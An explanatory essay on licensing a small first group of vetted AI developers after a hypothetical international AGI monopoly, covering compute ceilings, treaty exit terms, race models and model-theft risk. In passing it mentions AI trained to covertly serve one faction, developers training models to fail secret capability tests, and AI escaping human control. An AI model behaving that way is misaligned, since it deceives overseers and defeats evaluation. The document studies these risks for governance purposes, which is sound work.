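# Licensing a first group of vetted AI developers after an international monopoly

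## The exclusive phase and the proposal to license a few developers first

Several researchers have proposed that governments entrust the most capable artificial intelligence to one international project. During an exclusive phase, only that project could train the most powerful models, and member states would ban such training everywhere else. One way to end the monopoly would be to license a small number of vetted laboratories or companies to train models close to the project's best before other developers may do so. No such monopoly exists as of December 2026. Several companies compete at the frontier, and Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) described efforts towards an international agreement as still at a very early stage.

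### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model consists of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. A rival can also use a slower method, distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation does not require access to the weights, so a project that kept them perfectly secure could still leak some of its model's capability through the answers it sold.

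Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models from 2025. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) associates "frontier" with possible national and international threats and with training runs larger than any before them. That meant 10^26 FLOP at the time of writing, and the threshold rises as training runs grow. In a licensing scheme, a near-frontier model would fall below the project's best model but above what an unlicensed developer may train.

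Most of the proposals set their legal limit in FLOP because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one enforcement scheme in which states track chip production closely, let new chips go only to monitored data centres, and open their own measures to foreign verification. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) concede this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* and answer that the threshold would have to come down over time. A licence would have the same problem, since a fixed FLOP ceiling would let its holder train a stronger model each year.

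### Why anyone wants a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a finished model is too late if the model gained dangerous abilities during training, so somebody must watch the training itself and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires a single facility and a ban on training outside it.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give another reason to consider a monopoly, which is that it could require less intrusive inspection. If states keep their own large computing centres under an agreed cap, inspectors have to look inside those centres and tell permitted work from forbidden work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on an important military technology that had no substitute. If one international body controls an essential input, such as the supply of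 advanced chips, inspectors don't need to examine the details of national training runs. They only need to check that nobody can build the most powerful systems without that body. The precedent is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which concluded that inspection could not make atomic energy secure and proposed international control of uranium and thorium, including the mines, but the plan failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or verified limits would be most feasible for AI.

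The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more recent design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). In this plan, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill sees extra time as the main attraction of the exclusive phase. A project without close rivals could slow down both before and after reaching AGI, and he thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The project could also favour less dangerous uses and guard its model weights more easily.

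The chief worry is the concentration of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states might capture the body and shut the others out. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) go further in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, arguing that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. It could still hand power back, for instance by releasing its models, but "that would be the project's choice". Any plan to license outsiders later therefore assumes that the project will still answer to its members then.

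### Two designs and their missing endings

The Consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Nobody else would be allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and signatory states would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. The Consortium's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and increase capability slowly, stopping whenever they could not prove a model safe. They would work on isolated networks, in separate teams, after strict background checks. All signatories would share in the benefits, though few people would see the most sensitive research. The 10^24 limit reflects the models of 2023, and both open models that Scher and colleagues list already exceed it.

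The security rules would require staff to sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they leave, so a first outside licensee could not hire the people who know the work unless the Consortium released them. Hausenloy and colleagues also allow a looser variant, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This network would resemble a first group of licensees only in number, because its laboratories would belong to the monopoly.

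Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how the monopoly would end. They give no voting rules, expiry date or condition for lifting the ban, and they expressly leave the legislative detail aside. A related draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), comes closest to setting an end point. It describes the restriction as lasting "until experts and policymakers are confident" that people can develop and deploy such systems safely, but does not specify which experts or how confident they must be.

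MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", takes its name and much of its structure from the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. A coalition of nine founding states, led by the United States, would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the models. The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get no vote.

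Most decisions need a simple majority, which the US has on its own. Major decisions, including deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the founders' condition. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the two-thirds rule counted only equity with a vote, the US would hold 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass a major decision alone. With the founders' condition, it would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders. The draft also provides for permitting a member to train above 10^27 FLOP outside the project, but the list of major decisions does not include this permission.

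Unlike the Consortium, this plan sets a deadline. The treaty is explicitly interim, and members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. An expert committee would rule, if necessary, on whether AGI had been developed. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that people will design lasting institutions better after more thought and with help from AGI itself. The two-stage form comes from Intelsat, whose interim agreements of 1964 were replaced by definitive ones in 1973, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts.

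But the deadline applies to how members govern the project, not to the monopoly itself. The definitive arrangements could spread the right to train frontier models or leave it unchanged, and MacAskill doesn't specify which, or what happens if the members miss the deadline. Starting the five years at AGI is also awkward because, on MacAskill and Hadshar's own argument, that is roughly when the project might become impossible for anyone to control. By the end of the five years, there may be nobody left who can insist on a renegotiation. MacAskill presents the whole plan as tentative and unfinished, with specifics that are almost certainly wrong.

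A narrower monopoly would leave less AI development to reopen later. A note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, many developers could be free to work from the start.

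### How a restriction might end

Finke addresses the question that both designs omit, though for a compute cap rather than a monopoly. In this scenario, the NATO states and China agree to cap the compute used in training runs and later raise the cap in steps. A "relaxation condition" triggers an increase, and a "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently.

Existing treaties are poor guides because none of those Finke surveyed sets out criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. The survey covered six arms-control agreements (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention), as well as the Paris Agreement and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. Their exit provisions mostly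 cover a state that wants to leave before the goal is reached, often by giving notice and citing "extraordinary events". START combined such a clause with a 15-year term and an option for five more years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

Finke then graded seven kinds of relaxation condition on four tests: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real level of risk), verifiability (whether states can tell without dispute that it holds), the freedom it leaves each state, and precedent (its record in earlier agreements). Finke gave accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

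| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No recent harm from AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
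| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements and are not fully consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table. Only better preparedness, which covers safety research and society's readiness for the shock, is rated high for accuracy. Finke outlines several ways to measure it, from a council of experts to mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour, but recommends none because how to measure it is an open problem. A date is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of risk. It also lets developers prepare for a known day and gives lobbyists a vote to try to influence.

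This table lists the global project as a reason to loosen a cap, an idea Finke takes from Scher and colleagues. Other developers would stay under the original limits while the project went ahead. Finke notes that the project would still have to work out when further restrictions should begin and end, so founding it passes the exit problem to a new body, though one better placed to solve it.

Finke's own recommendation is a five-year agreement that leaves the criteria to be decided later. An organisation founded during the five years proposes the criteria, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state may withdraw earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it. The notice period matches the shortest time in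 which a frontier data centre has been built so far.

Even five years may be longer than a cap can hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other has less time to react. In one worked example, cooperation can be sustained only through month 18.9, less than a third of Finke's first term. That figure is specific to the example, which models a pause rather than a monopoly. Under a monopoly, the project can go on training, so its lead over a cheat need not shrink at the same rate, but the computing power available to the cheat grows in both cases.

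### A step between monopoly and general opening

If Finke's termination terms were applied to a monopoly, it would end abruptly. If the members could not agree on conditions or on an extension, the ban would lapse, and every developer with enough chips could immediately train frontier models. If the members kept extending the ban, the monopoly might never end. First-tier licensing is one possible step between these outcomes. The project keeps the sole right to train the most capable models, while a few vetted developers, the first-tier licensees, may train near-frontier models up to a ceiling on compute or capability. Everyone else waits for general opening, when any developer that meets published standards may train such near-frontier models.

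The closest published proposal is the tiered system in Miotti's *Taking control* (2023). Only the Consortium may train above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, and it does not interfere with developers below a lower "danger threshold". Between the two, a company may train if it convinces a regulator certified by the Consortium that the risk of extinction is acceptably low, though Miotti admits that experts do not yet know how to show this. Licensing therefore exists alongside the monopoly from the beginning and is open to any company that can make its case. Miotti expects the Consortium to revise the thresholds as techniques change but describes no stage at which the band between them widens into a general opening.

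Other phased plans follow different sequences. Belfield's US-led allied project starts with a pilot, attracts more investment, absorbs the remaining projects and then seeks agreements with adversaries. None of those steps lets developers leave the project. *A Narrow Path* begins with measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, continues with international institutions and ends with the scientific groundwork for powerful AI under human control. The essay *Keep the Future Human* does move from prohibition to licensing, but without a monopoly first. In its example, the US government asks companies to pause training runs above 10^27 FLOP, urges other countries that host AI development to take similar steps, and introduces American licensing rules within about a year. It may lift the pause if those countries refuse. None of these proposals specifies how many developers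 a monopoly would license first, what they would have to prove, or how long the rest would wait.

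## Whether to license a few developers, and how many

After some years of the exclusive phase, the project's members could keep the monopoly, hire companies to work inside it, license a few outside developers, open the field at once to everyone who meets a standard, or ban the most capable models for good. The nearest published comparison, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), weighs one Western project against several. It concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this a very uncertain guess. It assumes a Chinese rival, which a worldwide monopoly would already have absorbed or banned.

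### The alternatives to a first tier

The argument for keeping the monopoly is that a project without competitors can be more cautious. Hausenloy and colleagues expect a competitive market to favour unsafe systems because safer designs give up some capability, a loss they call a "safety tax". A monopoly can also keep a dangerous discovery secret. For example, if the project found a way to get the same abilities from a much smaller model, anyone who read about the method might apply it to the largest models and make them far stronger. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety.

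Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the members would hire companies to work inside the monopoly, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and own the resulting models. This brings in experienced engineers without creating a second owner of the weights, and two or more contractors could try different methods. But a contractor that depends on the project for income has little reason to expose the project's faults. In 2024 Forethought sketched a variant in which the central project does only the initial large-scale training and the safety testing. It must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. Customers would have several suppliers, though nobody outside the project would train a near-frontier model from scratch.

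If licensing opened at once to every developer that met a published standard, no official would pick the winners. Competing sellers would offer better products sooner and at lower prices. Forethought adds that rivals scrutinise each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. The difficulty is the number of applicants. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough for a state-of-the-art model. The licensing body might have to judge all of them in its first year, against a standard nobody had used before.

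The argument for never reopening development rests on the reason for having a limit at all, that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If that is true, it doesn't matter whether a company, an army or an international laboratory builds it, because a system that escapes human control does the same damage in each case. A threshold low enough to be certainly safe would tempt states to cross it for their own critical projects, while one high enough to leave doubt would be unsafe for an international project too. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend than one that exempts any group calling itself responsible.

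*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could bring countries to such a ban. In its model, two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose between a moratorium and racing. A country that races alone improves its odds of winning but accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. Whoever wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is small, the loser gets almost as much as the winner, so a country has little to gain by racing.

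The objection about what is built applies first to the project itself, and only then to licensees. States that fully accepted it would not have founded the project, but those that did still need a reason to let a second organisation train models. The best available reason is that a licensee would work only below a level the project had already reached and studied. This answers only part of the objection, because two models trained with the same compute can behave differently if their developers used different methods. The project's experience would therefore carry over only if it shared what it had learned and the ceiling for licensees stayed well below the level of its best model.

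### What a first tier could buy

A few independent developers could act as a check on the project. Forethought argues that competing projects have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. They could, for instance, help to discover a secret loyalty, where someone has trained an AI to covertly serve one person or faction. Forethought thinks a single project could write checks and balances into its rules, but that these would be easier to abandon than real competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Licences have the same weakness. If the project can cancel a licence, or controls the licensee's supply of chips, the licensee will hesitate to complain. The ceiling limits the check further. A developer confined to weaker models could still usefully notice and report abuse, but it would not be powerful enough to stop the project.

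The second gain would be variety in research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that research thrives when groups pursue different approaches independently and share their progress. Variety may also reduce the pressure to deploy too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that first-mover advantages can push firms to do this, and that it becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. A licensing body that chose three developers using nearly the same method would therefore get less new research and more pressure to deploy too early.

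A first tier would also test the licensing system. Inspectors could find out whether their reporting rules work while supervising three or four organisations rather than thirty. Members could also learn how well inspections, audits and incident reports work, because these happen often. They would learn much less about rare disasters. Suppose four licensees operate for two years and nobody steals a model. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a theft every year, the chance of that clean record would be 66 per cent, and if each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be 92 per cent. A clean record would therefore be only weak evidence of good security, and members should not treat it as proof of safety.

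Despite these gains, licensing a few developers first is open to the charge of favouritism. Bengio warns that if only a few laboratories may work with the most dangerous systems, those who control them "may wield dangerously excessive power", and names licensing requirements as one way this could happen. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions critics of the current proposals to slow AI who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The first licensees would gain staff, customers and experience that later applicants lacked, and could spend some of their earnings on lobbying. Opening development to everyone at once would avoid this problem. Keeping the full monopoly would too, but only by concentrating the privilege in the monopoly itself.

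### Would licensees race?

The best-known model of a race to build AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of its *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 (the teams don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

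Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε/*n*, since the team's safety level matters only if it wins. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

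The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at its maximum and μ = 2, so that ability can matter up to twice as much as skimping on safety, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
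| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information about capabilities. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster in this case falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, though, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when they know both capabilities and 56 per cent when each knows only its own.

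These teams compete for a single enormous prize, the first AI. Licensees would not, because the project would already hold it and a ceiling would put it out of their reach. The remaining prizes, such as customers or a good place in the next round of licensing, should produce less enmity. The teams also set their own safety level, whereas licensees would have to meet a minimum and undergo inspections. For both reasons, the model probably overstates the danger. But it also understates the danger in one respect, because only the winner's AI can do harm in the model, while any licensee's AI could fail or leak.

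Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the speed of development by letting each laboratory decide what share of its computing power to spend on making models stronger. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, so each counts only part of the danger that its own haste creates, while arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies at full speed face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With these inputs, the model puts the chance of catastrophe at 53 per cent for two racing laboratories and 81 per cent for four or five. A rule that sets one pace for all lowers it to 6 per cent. Even without a rule, three laboratories face only a 12 per cent chance if arriving early no longer helps them win the prize.

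This suggests that binding limits on pace matter more than whether three or five developers are licensed. A ceiling would limit pace only if it bound every licensee and left little to gain from reaching it first. Safety requirements alone would reduce risk less. When Gan raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent at all three laboratories, they also race harder, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. All these figures are illustrations, not predictions. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain. In the main version of the model, the industry's total danger at any given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so that version cannot show whether additional well-behaved licensees add risk. In another version, where each laboratory carries a fixed danger of its own, total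 risk rises with each laboratory added, up to the five that Gan tested.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a compatible result by a different argument. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and above a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms in the model shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. If the licensing body has a fixed supply of chips to hand out, this is a reason to divide it among few licensees.

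The models lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues would withhold this information in most cases. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In their model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

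The models disagree because they treat timing differently. In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, a firm can see a rival speed up and respond. Licences last for years, so the 2026 model is the better guide here. A licensing body could also see everything itself and tell licensees only whether each was keeping to the limits.

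*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players chose between safe and unsafe development and could see what their opponent did. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They were people playing a simplified game, not companies under inspection, but the result suggests that a licensing body that monitored only the leading developer might miss the firm more likely to take risks.

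### A network of laboratories, or many shareholders

Bengio proposes several laboratories that would not compete commercially. Each would be an independent nonprofit in a different democracy, funded mostly by governments, with the single mission of building AI that can defend humanity against rogue AI. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set common safety standards, and possibly pool their computing power. The rules would forbid any laboratory to use its technology for military or economic dominance. If one laboratory or its host country went wrong, the others would have comparably powerful AI to defend against it. First-tier licensees could not protect against the project in this way, because the ceiling would keep their models weaker than the project's.

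The laboratories would keep their work from the public but share it with each other. Gan gives a reason to think this would slow a race: if every laboratory passes on its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and all settle at the pace a common rule would set. Sharing would also weaken security, because a spy in one laboratory could learn what the whole network knows. If the licensees worked separately, a spy in one could learn only that licensee's secrets.

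The philosopher Nick Bostrom would spread ownership instead of adding developers. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and investors worldwide, including rival governments, buy shares. Bostrom's example has share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and perhaps a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The host government promises not to seize the company. To make that promise credible, foreign states might hold cryptographic keys that let them shut down the company's data centres if enough of them act together.

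Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should help customers. If it carries extraordinary risks, the leading developer may need time to pause, and the United States could then require a licence and issue only one. A single company has an advantage over a first tier of developers, because it can add shareholders without adding copies of the weights. But shareholders would depend on the company for most of their information about its models, and wealthier people would have more votes. Bostrom accepts this inequality, noting that a project owned by the US alone would give nothing to almost 96 per cent of the world's people.

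### The arithmetic of the number of licensees

Every licensee adds a place from which someone could steal a near-frontier model. If each site independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that all *n* sites keep theirs is 0.95^*n*, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95^*n*. The project counts as one site, so four licensees make five sites and nine make ten. The 30 sites in the table below correspond to Heim's estimate of how many organisations could assemble the computing power.

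| Sites | Independent risks | Partly shared risks | Entirely shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 48% | 5% |

Independence is a strong assumption, since licensees might buy the same chips and run the same software. The column for partly shared risks assumes a 3 per cent yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every site at once, plus about 2 per cent for each site's own failures, so each site still faces 5 per cent. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft is almost half lower than if the risks were independent. If all the risk came from one common flaw, the number of licensees would not affect this chance, but a thief who found the flaw could take every model on the same day. In all three columns, the average number of stolen models is 5 per cent of the number of sites.

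The sites may also differ in security. If one of five has a 20 per cent yearly risk and the others have 5 per cent, the chance of a loss rises from 23 to 35 per cent. Admitting one careless developer could therefore add nearly as much risk as doubling the number of sites, so the level of security required for a licence matters as much as the number of licences. Forethought points out that a lone project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, which could narrow the gap. But even if this doubled the project's yearly risk to 10 per cent, a single site would still be safer than five independent sites with 5 per cent each.

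The expected harm from theft depends on how much harm each theft does as well as how often thefts happen, and a lower ceiling on the licensees' models reduces the harm per theft. Suppose losing a licensee's model does a fraction *h* of the harm of losing the project's best. With *k* licensees, the expected harm is 1 + *kh* times that of the project alone. Without a ceiling, *h* is 1, and four licensees make the expected harm five times as large. If the ceiling brings *h* down to one tenth, four licensees raise it by 40 per cent and nine by 90 per cent. Correlation between thefts does not change these averages as long as each theft does separate harm. However, a ceiling low enough to make theft tolerable also leaves the licensees less able to contribute to frontier research and to check the project.

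As licensees are added, the benefit of each new one shrinks faster than the risk it adds. If each has an even chance of noticing and reporting serious misconduct by the project, independently of the others, two licensees would catch it 75 per cent of the time, four 94 per cent and nine almost always. Going from four to nine raises the chance of detection by 6 percentage points and, if the risks are independent, raises the yearly chance of a theft by 17 or 18. A trial of the licensing system also needs at least two participants, because with only one, inspectors could not tell a fault in the rules from a fault in the firm. On these invented but not unreasonable numbers, a first tier of about three or four licensees looks better than one of ten. If members doubt that they can hold the licensees to a ceiling, contracting the work out inside the project looks better than either.

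## What a licence allows, and how it is supervised and withdrawn

A first tier makes sense only if the licensing body can hold licensees below the project's level and notice when one of them breaks the terms. The closest thing to a template is a clause in Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". It lets a member country train a model above 10^27 FLOP outside the project if the organisation running the project approves and the member accepts oversight to verify that the training does not give the model "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D" (research and development). The organisation may change the 10^27 threshold as it learns more about what models can do and as algorithms improve.

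### Testing the approval clause

In 2026, few models, if any, would exceed the limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the limit. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on backslashN's Shortform (2026) points out that the company's largest models may still have used more. Existing laws set lower thresholds, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives as 10^25 FLOP for the European Union and 10^26 for California and New York. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June.

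The condition about automating research applies only above the line, so a smaller model that could automate research would need neither approval nor oversight. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds no agreed way to measure such automation and notes that each developer publishes different statistics. Companies already report that AI speeds up their research. If the word "meaningfully" in the condition covers these speedups, the condition rules out almost any near-frontier model that programs well.

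A more exact wording could draw on Tadepalli's model, which separates capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the research that each unit of computing power yields on those tasks). In the model, progress accelerates without more chips or people only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49 per cent of the simulations. A licence could therefore cap the share of a fixed list of research tasks that an AI model may complete. The licensing body would have to keep the list secret and renew it, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them.

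The clause also has large gaps. Members need permission for runs above a set size, but there is no upper limit, so an approved run could be as large as the project's own. The clause binds countries, not developers, and doesn't cover sales, how long an approval lasts or how it can be withdrawn. A first-tier licence would need two thresholds, a low one where supervision starts and a higher one that no licensee may cross.

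### How fast a compute ceiling loses its meaning

Suppose the project's best model took 10^27 FLOP and licensees may use up to 10^26, so the gap *g* is a factor of 10. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years, matching the project's model takes 10^27/*r*^*t* FLOP. A licensee can legally train such a model once *r*^*t* reaches *g*, at *t* = ln(*g*)/ln(*r*).

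Estimates of *r* vary widely. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds about 1.6 when training data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older standard figure of 3, based on models from 2012 to 2023, but gets 16 to 60 from models released between 2023 and 2025. The best general estimate is probably Anson Ho's in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is about 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but the estimate covers all stages of training and includes the effect of better data, which may account for most of the gain.

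Licensees would be catching up with a level the project had already reached, which tends to be easier than getting there first. The catch-up study's estimate is a factor of about 20 over the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. The table shows how many months it would be before a licensee at a fixed ceiling could match the project's original model.

| Yearly factor *r* | Threefold gap | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
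|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 28 | 59 | 118 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 20 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 60 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

A tenfold gap lasts 40 months at the bottom of Ho's range (*r* = 2) and seven months at the top (*r* = 50). A much lower ceiling adds little time. At *r* = 10, cutting the licensees' compute by another nine-tenths widens the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold but adds only one year.

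Meanwhile the project would probably keep improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the project kept up that pace, a tenfold gap in compute would become fiftyfold after a year. Under a fixed ceiling, therefore, the models that a thief could take from licensees become more dangerous each year, while the licensees fall further behind the project and become less useful as a check on it. If the project paused, the licensees would catch up with it on the timetable above.

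To hold the licensees' capability constant, the licensing body would have to divide the ceiling by *r* every year, for example from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP after one year at *r* = 10. Writing a fixed rate of reduction into the licence would be unwise, because all the estimates of *r* come from years of open competition. A ban on most frontier development might slow progress, and automated research might speed it up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that one of OpenAI's measures of progress has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger training runs also improve that measure, so it is not *r*, but the acceleration is a reason to distrust older trends. Reviewing the ceiling every six months would limit the drift between reviews to about a factor of 3 at *r* = 10 and 4.5 at *r* = 20.

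### What the ceiling should measure

Even counting the compute is difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat part of a run that crashed, or test an experimental technique that failed. It is also unclear when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release. A licence could avoid most of these disputes by counting everything, but this would discourage some harmless experiments.

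Other methods raise capability with little or no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing thresholds ignore the compute a model uses while answering, although using more can produce better answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can also adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally. A ceiling applied to each run separately would miss a licensee that built one strong system out of several permitted runs.

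A licence could instead limit ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a shared measure based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers call the prediction error the loss, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor AI behaviour better. A licensing body could use the same measure to cap ability, and better algorithms would not weaken this cap in the way they weaken a limit in FLOP.

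But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

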